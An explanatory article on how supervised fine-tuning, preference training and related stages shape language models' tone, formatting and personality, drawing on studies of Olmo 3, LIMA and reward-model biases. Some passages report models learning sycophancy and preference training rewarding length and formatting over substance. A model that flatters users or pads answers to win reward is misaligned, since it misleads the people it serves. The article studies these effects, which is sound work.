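# How Post-Training Shapes the Conversational Style and Personality of Language Models

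## Training stages and the qualities they change

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns its conversational style in two broad phases. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict text from web pages, books, code and other documents. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the model into an assistant. In this phase the model learns to answer questions in a fairly steady tone, with habits of phrasing that regular users come to recognise. Post-training usually runs in stages, which use different material and change the model's prose in different ways.

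A language model predicts tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to build several open models, writes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) that models often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens. This phase trains the model only to predict the next token, whoever wrote it, so nothing in it rewards helpfulness or good manners.

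The result is a base model. Lambert compares how a base model and a post-trained model of the same size complete the sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, the post-trained model, named Bush in a full sentence, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

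Suppose, as an invented example, that someone types "Write a message to a friend who failed an exam." A base model may continue as if this were the first line of a school worksheet, adding "Use at least 80 words and two past-tense verbs." It may instead produce a forum thread about the friend, or even write the requested message in the voice of a teenager or a school counsellor. All of these are plausible continuations, and which one appears depends on chance and the preceding text.

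*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author. Predicting the next line of a story or a forum argument requires some representation of the person speaking, so the model learns a large repertoire of characters during pretraining. All three researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and they credit the idea to earlier writers. They say a base model can already serve as a crude assistant. A developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", perhaps preceded by sample conversations, and the model continues with what such a character would probably say. A shorter summary by Anthropic describes the Assistant at this stage as "pure roleplay". Post-training then refines that one character. When Anthropic mapped characters inside three models, consultants and analysts were close to the trained assistant, while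 ghosts and hermits were farthest away. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but it explains why a base model has no voice of its own even though it can sound like almost anyone.

### What each stage takes in

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first in most recipes. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. When the examples are instructions with responses, this stage is also called instruction tuning. The model still learns by prediction, but it now imitates only replies to requests. By Lambert's count, OpenAI's InstructGPT used about ten thousand such examples in 2022 and Tülu 3 about a million in 2024. After this stage, the model gives the exam request the sort of answer its author expected: "Hi Sam, I'm sorry about your exam. I know how hard you worked. Call me if you want to talk."

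Some qualities are easy to recognise but hard to define. Lambert compares two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One describes how the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing"; the other is about people who built a special rocket. Preference optimisation uses comparisons like this one. A person, or nowadays often another language model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these picks to train a reward model, which scores any answer by how much raters would probably like it. They then train the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its SFT version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the preferred and rejected answers.

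The model can learn whatever qualities raters tend to pick in this way, whether or not anyone intended it. If raters favour warmth and thoroughness, the model may now open the note to Sam with "Failing an exam can feel crushing", write three versions under bold headings, and end by offering to adjust the tone.

Character training aims to give a model chosen traits of manner and attitude, such as curiosity or warmth. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* points out that developers use the same methods as before, with a more precise target. They choose the traits, often listing them in a document called a constitution, and build examples and comparisons around them. They may also remove stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the training data. A model with a dry sense of humour might write, "Sam. Rotten exam, by all accounts. Pizza at seven?" Companies have published little about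 how they do this, and Lambert described the practice as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program's checks instead of judgments of taste. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code several times, a program compares the result with a known answer or runs the tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Tone does not affect the reward, and no program can verify that a message is consoling, so the note to Sam might come out much as before. It might also change as a side effect, for instance if a model that has learned to work through problems at length starts to plan the message before writing it. RLVR could directly train the model to meet a request for exactly forty words, because a program can check the word count.

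### Style, personality, creativity and human-likeness

Style is an answer's length, layout, word choice, sentence structure and tone. A reply that offers Sam sympathy in two plain sentences differs in style from one that offers the same sympathy under three bold headings.

Personality here means a pattern of manner and expressed attitude that stays stable across conversations, and the word implies nothing about inner experience. Sarcasm counts as personality if it recurs across topics as different as exams, recipes and tax forms, rather than appearing in a single reply. Lambert describes a small Llama model that was trained towards several different personalities, each of which was then asked where to buy steroids. Every version declined to help, but the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches, and the poetic one mentioned rivers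 carving stone.

An answer is creative if its content is new and fits the purpose. A message that reminds Sam that the sender failed four driving tests is more creative than a well-written paragraph of sympathy. But a single answer is weak evidence of a model's creativity, because the model may tell everybody the same story. Researchers therefore also look at output diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ.

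Human-likeness can mean producing text that is statistically similar to people's, behaving similarly to people, or passing for a person. A single reply can be human-like in one of these senses but not another. Marks and colleagues give an example of a model describing itself as human, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. The same reply had headings and bold labels, which hardly anyone would use in conversation.

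Instructions can also produce any of these qualities. A developer can use a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation, to ask for brevity, cheerfulness or pirate speech. The prompt affects only that conversation, while training changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its predictions, so the model shows the quality without being asked.

*Open Character Training* (2025), by Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and Hubinger, tested whether models would keep a character when told to break out of it. Lambert reports that models easily dropped characters set by a system prompt but kept showing the traits of trained ones. Steering, a third method that adjusts the model's internal activity as it generates text, gave inconsistent results from one model to another.

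### Olmo 3 and its three lines

Comparing two commercial chatbots does not separate the manner each was trained to have from the manner its instructions request, or from the effects of pretraining text, model size and every later training stage. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the training data and code, together with a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage. The models are small, with 7 or 32 billion parameters, so results on them may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. They remain in use. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the base, SFT, DPO and final Instruct checkpoints of Olmo 3 and its December 2025 update, Olmo 3.1, among the models downloaded for the study in early autumn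 2026.

Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement (2025) describes a family of models trained along several paths from one base model. Think models write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Instruct models answer directly and are meant for everyday chat and for using outside tools such as a search engine. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning (RL), mainly so that researchers can study that step alone. The figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter size.

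| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | About 2.3 million examples with reasoning written out | 200,000 prompts | About 105,000 prompts |
| Instruct | About 2.2 million examples with reasoning removed | About 260,000 prompts | About 172,000 prompts |
| RL-Zero | None | None | Separate runs for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and one for a mixture |

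The lines overlap more than the table shows. Instruct training starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint because Ettinger and colleagues found that this raised benchmark scores and barely affected the length of answers. The reinforcement learning stage combines verifiable rewards with grades from another language model for general chat, so training again depends partly on taste. The base model's developers had also already added instruction data and reasoning traces during midtraining, a late part of pretraining on selected material.

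Still, two neighbouring checkpoints differ only in the last training step, so they have far more in common than two finished products do. The Think and Instruct lines allow a second comparison because they go through the same sequence of methods with different data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 of these checkpoints to examine whether the loss of variety in answers is associated with the method or the data.

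*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed four traits through the 7-billion-parameter model: malice, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), rudeness and humour. Such a trait corresponds to a direction in the numbers that a model computes as it writes, and adding more of that direction makes the output, for example, ruder or more flattering. The team could extract such directions after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although humour barely emerged even by the end. Directions from early checkpoints still worked when added to the finished Instruct model. This is consistent with the view that a model develops a range of traits in pretraining and that post-training draws on them.

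The later stages changed how strongly the directions affected the model. SFT weakened only the rudeness direction. The effect of the malice direction rose at that stage, though the team thinks this probably reflects an easier measurement more than a real change. The effects of the malice and sycophancy directions dropped at DPO, and RLVR added little. These measurements record how far a model moves under an artificial push, not how rude or flattering it is in ordinary use.

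Comparing checkpoints from a single training sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from what it inherited, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) explains this problem and avoids it by training models along five paths, including DPO before reinforcement learning and the reverse, which few groups do.

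*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) treats its comparison of public checkpoints as observational. In a model from the earlier Olmo 2 family, failures in a recall task fell from 194 in 400 to 58 during SFT and then hardly changed. Comparing checkpoints cannot show whether the training objective or the examples caused the drop. Likewise, the claim that "DPO reduced sycophancy" applies only to DPO on particular data after a particular SFT stage.

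### The "just style" dispute

Early critics dismissed post-training as "just style transfer". Lambert's lecture traces this attitude partly to *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023), which argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. That argument can easily lead to the view that post-training changes only style and that style is unimportant.

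In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert mostly disputes the second half of that view. He argues that people buy retellings of stories they already know, that the presentation of information can't be cleanly separated from its content, and that training would have some value even if it only made a model more fun to use. He shows how Tülu 3 explains RLHF after SFT and again after DPO. The SFT answer is four paragraphs of continuous prose. The DPO answer gives similar information at greater length, with numbered points, bold labels and sections on applications and challenges. Not everyone would consider this an improvement, and Lambert concedes that many developers took "chattiness" much too far to raise their scores on automatic chat tests.

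He is closer to the critics on the first half than his title suggests. He believes post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, and he leaves open whether very large reinforcement learning runs teach new ones.

Style and ability are hard to separate in the Olmo 3 scores. On AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 8.2 per cent after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. The Think model of the same size, which writes out its reasoning, scored 66.2 after SFT alone, so part of the Instruct model's gain may come from showing more of its working. Writing longer answers is a change in style that can also help a model solve mathematics problems correctly.

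Ettinger and colleagues encountered the same entanglement when they tried to stop the Instruct models from rambling. They filtered the chat portion of their preference data so that the preferred and rejected answers differed by at most 100 tokens in length. The models became more concise but scored lower on mathematics. The developers kept the change because they almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal trials, which they call "vibe tests". After reinforcement learning, the concise version also scored higher on benchmarks. For the smaller model, they suspect the cause was that stage's limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, within which a terser model could fit more useful work. Lambert was on the team, so these results are not independent support for his case.

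## How instruction tuning sets a default voice

SFT trains a model to copy everything in its example answers, including their layout and stock phrases. For each example, training reduces a quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the example answer, and $y_{<t}$ are the answer tokens before position $t$. The model, with parameters $\theta$, gives each answer token a probability. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so it falls as the example answer becomes more probable. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives this formula for the now common case in which another model wrote the answers. The sum leaves out the prompt tokens, so the loss does not train the model to write like a user.

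During instruction tuning, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Suppose an example answer reads "Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra." If the base model has learned this fact, it will probably give "Canberra" a high probability by the time it reaches that word. It will probably give "Great question!" a much lower one, because many different things follow questions in its pretraining text. Training therefore does more to raise the probability of the greeting than that of the fact. The same applies to bullet points, bold labels and cautious phrases. If the examples often include hedges, the model learns to hedge too, whether or not the answer is uncertain.

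*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) divides this loss into one part for tokens that carry skill and another for tokens that carry style. Earlier work did not separate them because a base model picks up a new style easily, usually without harm to its abilities. The division matters more for a model that already has a strong style of its own, so in this method a more capable model generates the skill tokens and the model being trained generates the style tokens.

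### From human writers to other models

At first, people wrote the answers used for instruction tuning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in unusual detail how they gave answers by many writers a consistent voice. Of their 1,000 examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short or very long, mentioned other answers, or used "I" or "my". They chose Reddit stories by hand because popular posts there were often sarcastic. In wikiHow articles, they changed "This article" to "The following answer". They also wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

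Developers soon found a cheaper source of training examples in language models. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) traces this change to Self-Instruct, a method in which language models write instructions, and to Alpaca, whose developers used an OpenAI model to expand 175 starting tasks into 52,000 instructions. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the practice, known as distillation, spread because models became more reliable than people at writing answers to many kinds of request. Laboratories also train large models for internal use and use their answers to improve other models.

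A student model trained in this way inherits some of its teacher's manner. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained small students from four starting models on answers from three different teachers. To remove the topic and most of the vocabulary, the team replaced every word in a model's answers with its part of speech, then counted sequences of three to five labels. The students reproduced their teachers' characteristic sentence patterns, and the team used these patterns to identify the teacher of 18 out of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 out of 19 trained on conversation.

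A model's resemblance to its teacher can survive later training. In 13 public training sequences, the resemblance rose at SFT and stayed above its original level at every later checkpoint. Jang and colleagues' method also identified the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the source behind all twelve public models descended from two of its students, although ten of the twelve had since gone through reward-based or self-play training without any new R1 answers. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) had already found that such patterns carry over from teacher to student, though its method identified teachers much less reliably. Jang and colleagues found that more SFT on other answers can hide the original source, and their method does not reliably distinguish closely related teachers. They also note that the developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so even a fully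 documented open model may get part of its voice from a commercial one.

### How superficial is the change?

Zhou and colleagues built their small dataset to test their argument about pretraining and format, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. If later training mainly teaches a format, a few good examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on their 1,000 examples to produce LIMA, then had crowd workers compare its answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. The workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, and in 65 per cent of those with an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also generally beat an Alpaca model of the same size trained on 52 times as many examples.

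Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. With Llama 2, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and in its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The tokens whose ranking differed most between the two models were often "However", "Here", "Thank", the start of a numbered list, or part of an apology or safety warning. Words carrying facts mostly ranked similarly in both. Two other pairs of models, in which the tuned model had only been through SFT, gave similar results.

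Base and tuned models differed most in the first few tokens of a response. A base model could continue fluently with a correct answer once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The". Lin and colleagues then gave base models a system prompt and three examples in an assistant's style, without further training. On the researchers' own test set, the strongest base models prompted this way matched or beat their tuned counterparts.

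These percentages can understate the change, because at every position the base model was given an answer that the tuned model had already started. On its own, the base model might have diverged from the first word onward, and a single "1." can turn an essay into a list. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) supports this reading, finding that a few stylistic tokens were enough to push a base model into the narrow range of outputs typical of tuned models. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the token comparison on reasoning and mathematics tasks and found that SFT shifted far more tokens than reinforcement learning did. Many of the shifts were in formatting and phrasing.

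A model can learn to sound like a good assistant without becoming one. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) trained open models on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the models did no better than their base versions on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving. In one example, both ChatGPT and an imitation model explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitation model's was entirely wrong. Imitation did work for a narrow skill, as models trained only on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions became much better at answering such questions.

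Later work has challenged the claim about abilities more than the claim about style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving as they added more. They also trained one copy of Llama 3 on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA study's comparison prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answers on 84.4 per cent of the problems and the mathematics copy's on 0.24 per cent. A judge that favours a chatty style can therefore make SFT look completely successful after very few examples.

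Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to make the dispute more precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They asked how short a program with access to a model's parameters could be and still reach a given score on a task. For some tasks, a program of about 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong results from a pretrained model. Getting the pretrained model's best results could take megabytes or even gigabytes, but a post-trained model reached the same level with a far shorter program. On this account, pretraining supplies much of the ability and post-training makes it far easier to access.

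A rhetorical habit can follow the same pattern. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports an internal direction for drawing analogies in all seven base models tested. This direction had almost no effect on what the Gemma 2 base models wrote, while the Qwen 2.5 base models already used it. The stylistic half of the LIMA argument has therefore held up fairly well, provided "style" includes making existing habits the default, but the argument has not held up as a general claim that later training adds no ability.

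### The 17-model probe study

Mahapatra (2026) argues in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that the familiar AI style has a cause other than SFT. If SFT makes certain phrases and layouts the default, tuned models should use them more than base models do. The study covers four small models that Mahapatra trained from scratch and 13 existing ones: five base models, five instruction-tuned models and three commercial systems (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each model wrote 1,000 texts from 15 expository prompts, such as a request for a detailed analysis of remote work. A program counted 24 features in the texts by matching exact words, punctuation and layout marks.

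Mahapatra divided each feature's rate in a model's output by its rate in a sample of 100,000 documents from a pretraining collection. The sample came from Dolma for the OLMo models, which had trained on it, and from the Pile for the others, often as a stand-in for training data that the developers had not published. A value of 100 per cent means that the feature was as common in the model's output as in the sample.

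| Feature | Average of 13 models (% of baseline) | Highest value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown headers | 16,853 | 209,675 (OLMo 2 1B Instruct) |
| "In conclusion" | 5,048 | 24,791 (OLMo 2 1B Instruct) |
| "Delve into" | 3,660 | 17,759 (Llama 3.1 8B, base) |
| Bullet points | 3,063 | 13,855 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Numbered lists | 1,949 | 5,181 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| "However" opening a sentence | 332 | 813 (Llama 3.1 8B, base) |
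| Parentheses | 23.2 | 74.7 (OLMo 2 1B, base) |
| Em dashes | 18.4 | 129.0 (GPT-4o mini) |
| Semicolons | 3.2 | 11.5 (OLMo 2 1B, base) |

On average, 19.9 of the 24 features differed from the baseline by more than a tenth. Some habits often associated with chatbots hardly appeared. No model began a sentence with "Certainly" or "Absolutely", and only GPT-4o mini used more em dashes than the baseline.

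The largest percentages depend as much on the baseline as on the models. Headers make up 0.034 per cent of tokens in the Pile but only 0.000042 per cent in Dolma, roughly 800 times less. The OLMo model's 209,675 per cent therefore amounts to about nine headers in every 10,000 tokens. The same output would score about 260 per cent against the Pile. That model also accounts for nearly all of the 16,853 per cent average; the other twelve average about 785 per cent.

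The baseline also does not match the task, because The Pile and Dolma contain many kinds of document, whereas the prompts all asked for formal explanation. Mahapatra attributes the excess partly to this mismatch, which the paper calls "context shift", meaning that a request for an analysis brings out the habits of analytical documents. Mahapatra also argues that some features reinforce themselves, since a model that has written one numbered item will probably write a second. Both ideas are plausible, but Mahapatra did not test them directly. Comparing the models' answers with people's answers to the same 15 prompts would show how much of the excess comes from the genre.

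Mahapatra tested a possible remedy on the four new models by rewarding them during pretraining, to different degrees, for spreading probability over more tokens. A weak reward brought the average feature rate closest to the baseline, at 96 per cent. Mahapatra prefers the strongest reward, which gave 78 per cent and much more varied text, and calls the result closer to human style than the commercial systems. But that reward also made the model much less certain of the next token, as if it were choosing among about 787 equally likely ones, up from 48 without the reward. An average near 100 per cent can also combine overuse of some features with underuse of others. This model used numbered lists about three times as often as the baseline and hardly any headers.

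Mahapatra concludes from four comparisons between a base model and its tuned version that instruction tuning and preference training do not add to the divergence. The average rate rose from 8.1 to 104.6 times the baseline in OLMo 2, from 4.0 to 10.9 in Llama 3.2 and from 2.9 to 7.0 in Mistral 7B. It fell from 12.4 to 10.6 in Llama 3.1. The p-values ranged from 0.26 to 0.89, so differences this large would be unsurprising even if tuning had no effect.

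These results would be just as unsurprising if tuning had a large effect. The test is too weak to detect a thirteenfold rise, probably because one or two extreme features dominate each average. To show that tuning makes no difference, a researcher would have to decide how small a difference counts as negligible and then rule out anything larger.

The study found no statistically detectable shift from post-training as a whole, but its comparisons cannot isolate the effect of preference training. According to Mahapatra, both tuned Llama models had been through RLHF, and the study includes no SFT checkpoint from before that stage. The Mistral comparison also pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

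Other comparisons do find differences. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measured how often a reply reuses grammatical structures from the previous turn. All eight tuned models did this more than their base versions. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, a unanimous result would have a probability of 0.0078 with eight pairs and 0.125 with four. Part of the increase arose because the tuned models' replies contained more structure that could match. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that base models often came closer to human style than tuned ones, depending on the language. Mahapatra's test therefore probably missed a real effect of tuning.

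### The chat template as a cue

Comparing base and tuned models is also difficult because the prompt often changes along with the training. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that some variation in Olmo stories had already disappeared by the SFT stage. But they point out that the base model received plain story text, while the later checkpoints received an instruction inside a chat template.

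A chat template is a fixed arrangement of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Developers usually introduce its special tokens only in post-training. Zhou and colleagues created a new end-of-turn token so that it would carry no meaning from pretraining. The model therefore learns what such a token suggests from the examples around it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong this association can be. Given only the markers that open a user's turn, OLMo 2 generated questions and answers resembling its post-training data, including a multiple-choice mathematics problem almost identical to a training example.

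*The Price of Format* (Yun, An et al., 2025) measured how the template affects the variety of answers while keeping the model fixed. Five tuned models received the same requests across nine tasks, both in the full template and as bare text. Bare text gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When asked 1,024 times for a random news item, templated requests produced headlines overwhelmingly about science, while bare requests also produced plenty about sport, health and politics. One of the five models was an SFT-only version of Tülu 3, so the effect does not depend on preference training.

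The special tokens were only part of the cue, since replacing them with meaningless strings, or keeping only the words "user" and "assistant", restored only a little of the variety. The template also made the model's next token more predictable from the start of an answer, where Lin and colleagues had found the largest shifts between base and tuned models.

A model trained with the template performs worse without it. In a follow-up experiment, Yun and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Tülu 3's instruction data. It solved 39 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with the template and 24 per cent without it. Another copy, trained on the same data without chat formatting, solved 44 per cent and gave more varied answers than the templated model on eight of the nine tasks.

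## How preference training rewards a manner of answering

People can often tell which of two answers is better more easily than they can write a good one. OpenAI relied on this when it built InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company trained GPT-3 with SFT and then with RLHF based on people's rankings of model outputs. Evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

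A ranking applies to the whole answer, however. When a rater picks an answer for its correct facts, the choice also counts in favor of its bullet points and cheerful opening, and the training data don't record the rater's reason.

### From paired answers to a score

Developers usually turn such choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a rater choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

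$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If one scores 0.2 higher, its chance rises to 55 per cent, and if it scores 1 higher, to 73 per cent.

Nobody can observe these scores directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual design, which is a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training reduces this loss:

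$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The reward model's loss falls as it scores the preferred answer further above the rejected one. If preferred answers contain bullet points more often than rejected ones do, the model can reduce its loss by giving higher scores to answers with bullet points, even if no rater chose an answer because of them.

The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, normally its own SFT version:

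$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the assistant's answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more probable those answers are under the new model than under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the assistant close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and helps preserve variety.

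### How a slight preference becomes a habit

This objective has an exact solution:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the reference model's answers use bullet points, that these earn 0.2 more reward than the others, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of a bulleted answer start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and rise by a factor of $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2$, about 7.4, to 1.85. Bulleted answers then make up about 65 per cent of the total, even though a reward difference of 0.2 means that raters choose the bulleted answer only 55 per cent of the time. If $\beta$ were 0.05, the same reward difference would raise the share to 93 per cent.

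Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A trait becomes more common if answers with it have a larger average exponential factor than answers without it. The size of the change also depends on how common the trait is in the reference answers. If only 1 per cent of them had bullet points, the same extra reward would raise the share to about 7 per cent. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate the average and reverse the direction of the change.

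DPO reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula above expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from the other. That leaves a loss containing only the assistant and its reference model:

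$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO step makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly. Under ideal conditions, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum. In practice they can produce different models, because DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers while reinforcement learning keeps scoring new ones as the model changes.

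### Length

Models tend to write longer answers after preference training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on Stack Exchange, and synthetic comparisons of conversations (RLCD). They then grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band, where length barely varied.

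In a second experiment, they replaced the learned reward with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Simulated raters built on OpenAI models compared the resulting model's answers with the SFT model's.

| Preference data | Tokens per answer, before and after training | Share of reward gain within length bands | Wins against SFT, learned reward | Wins against SFT, length-only reward |
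|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Length therefore accounts for most of the reward gain on two of the three datasets. On the third, Stack Exchange, the SFT answers were already close to the maximum length, so there was less reward to gain by extending them.

The simulated raters may favour length, which could explain some of the length-only reward's success but not all of it. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight SFT answers and kept the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of comparisons. The model trained on the length-only reward won 56 per cent with answers averaging 118 tokens. Training for longer answers while staying close to the SFT model apparently also made the answers more descriptive.

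The length bias was hard to remove from the reward model. On WebGPT, balancing the preference data for length eliminated the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Stronger penalties and limits during reinforcement learning shortened the answers, but never to the length of the SFT model's answers.

### Lists, bold type and emoji

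In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) looked for similar biases in layout. They began with nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The winning answers were longer and used more bold text, lists and exclamation marks than the losing ones, but not more emoji or links. This doesn't prove that visitors like lists for their own sake, since better models may use more of them.

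To test automatic judges more cleanly, the team took answers that contained a certain format, removed only that format and asked each judge to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per format. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5 per cent of cases, the one with emoji in 86.75 per cent and the one with a list in 75.75 per cent. One widely used open reward model chose the version with bold text in 95.5 per cent of cases, but the one with emoji in only 15 per cent. The habits a model picks up can therefore depend on which judge its developers used.

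A small amount of data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons from which they had removed every answer containing a list, and it scored the answer with a list higher 51 per cent of the time. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, in an amount equal to 0.7 per cent of the data, this rose to 77.5 per cent. Adding the same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the figure for bold text from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

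They then trained assistants with these reward models. DPO increased the use of lists and bold text in every case, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. Methods that repeatedly generated and scored new answers had a stronger effect. One round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000. The formula for the optimum may explain this, because each round of these methods used the previous round's model as its new reference, so the exponential factor applied again. In the invented example, a second round would raise the share of bulleted answers from 65 to 93 per cent.

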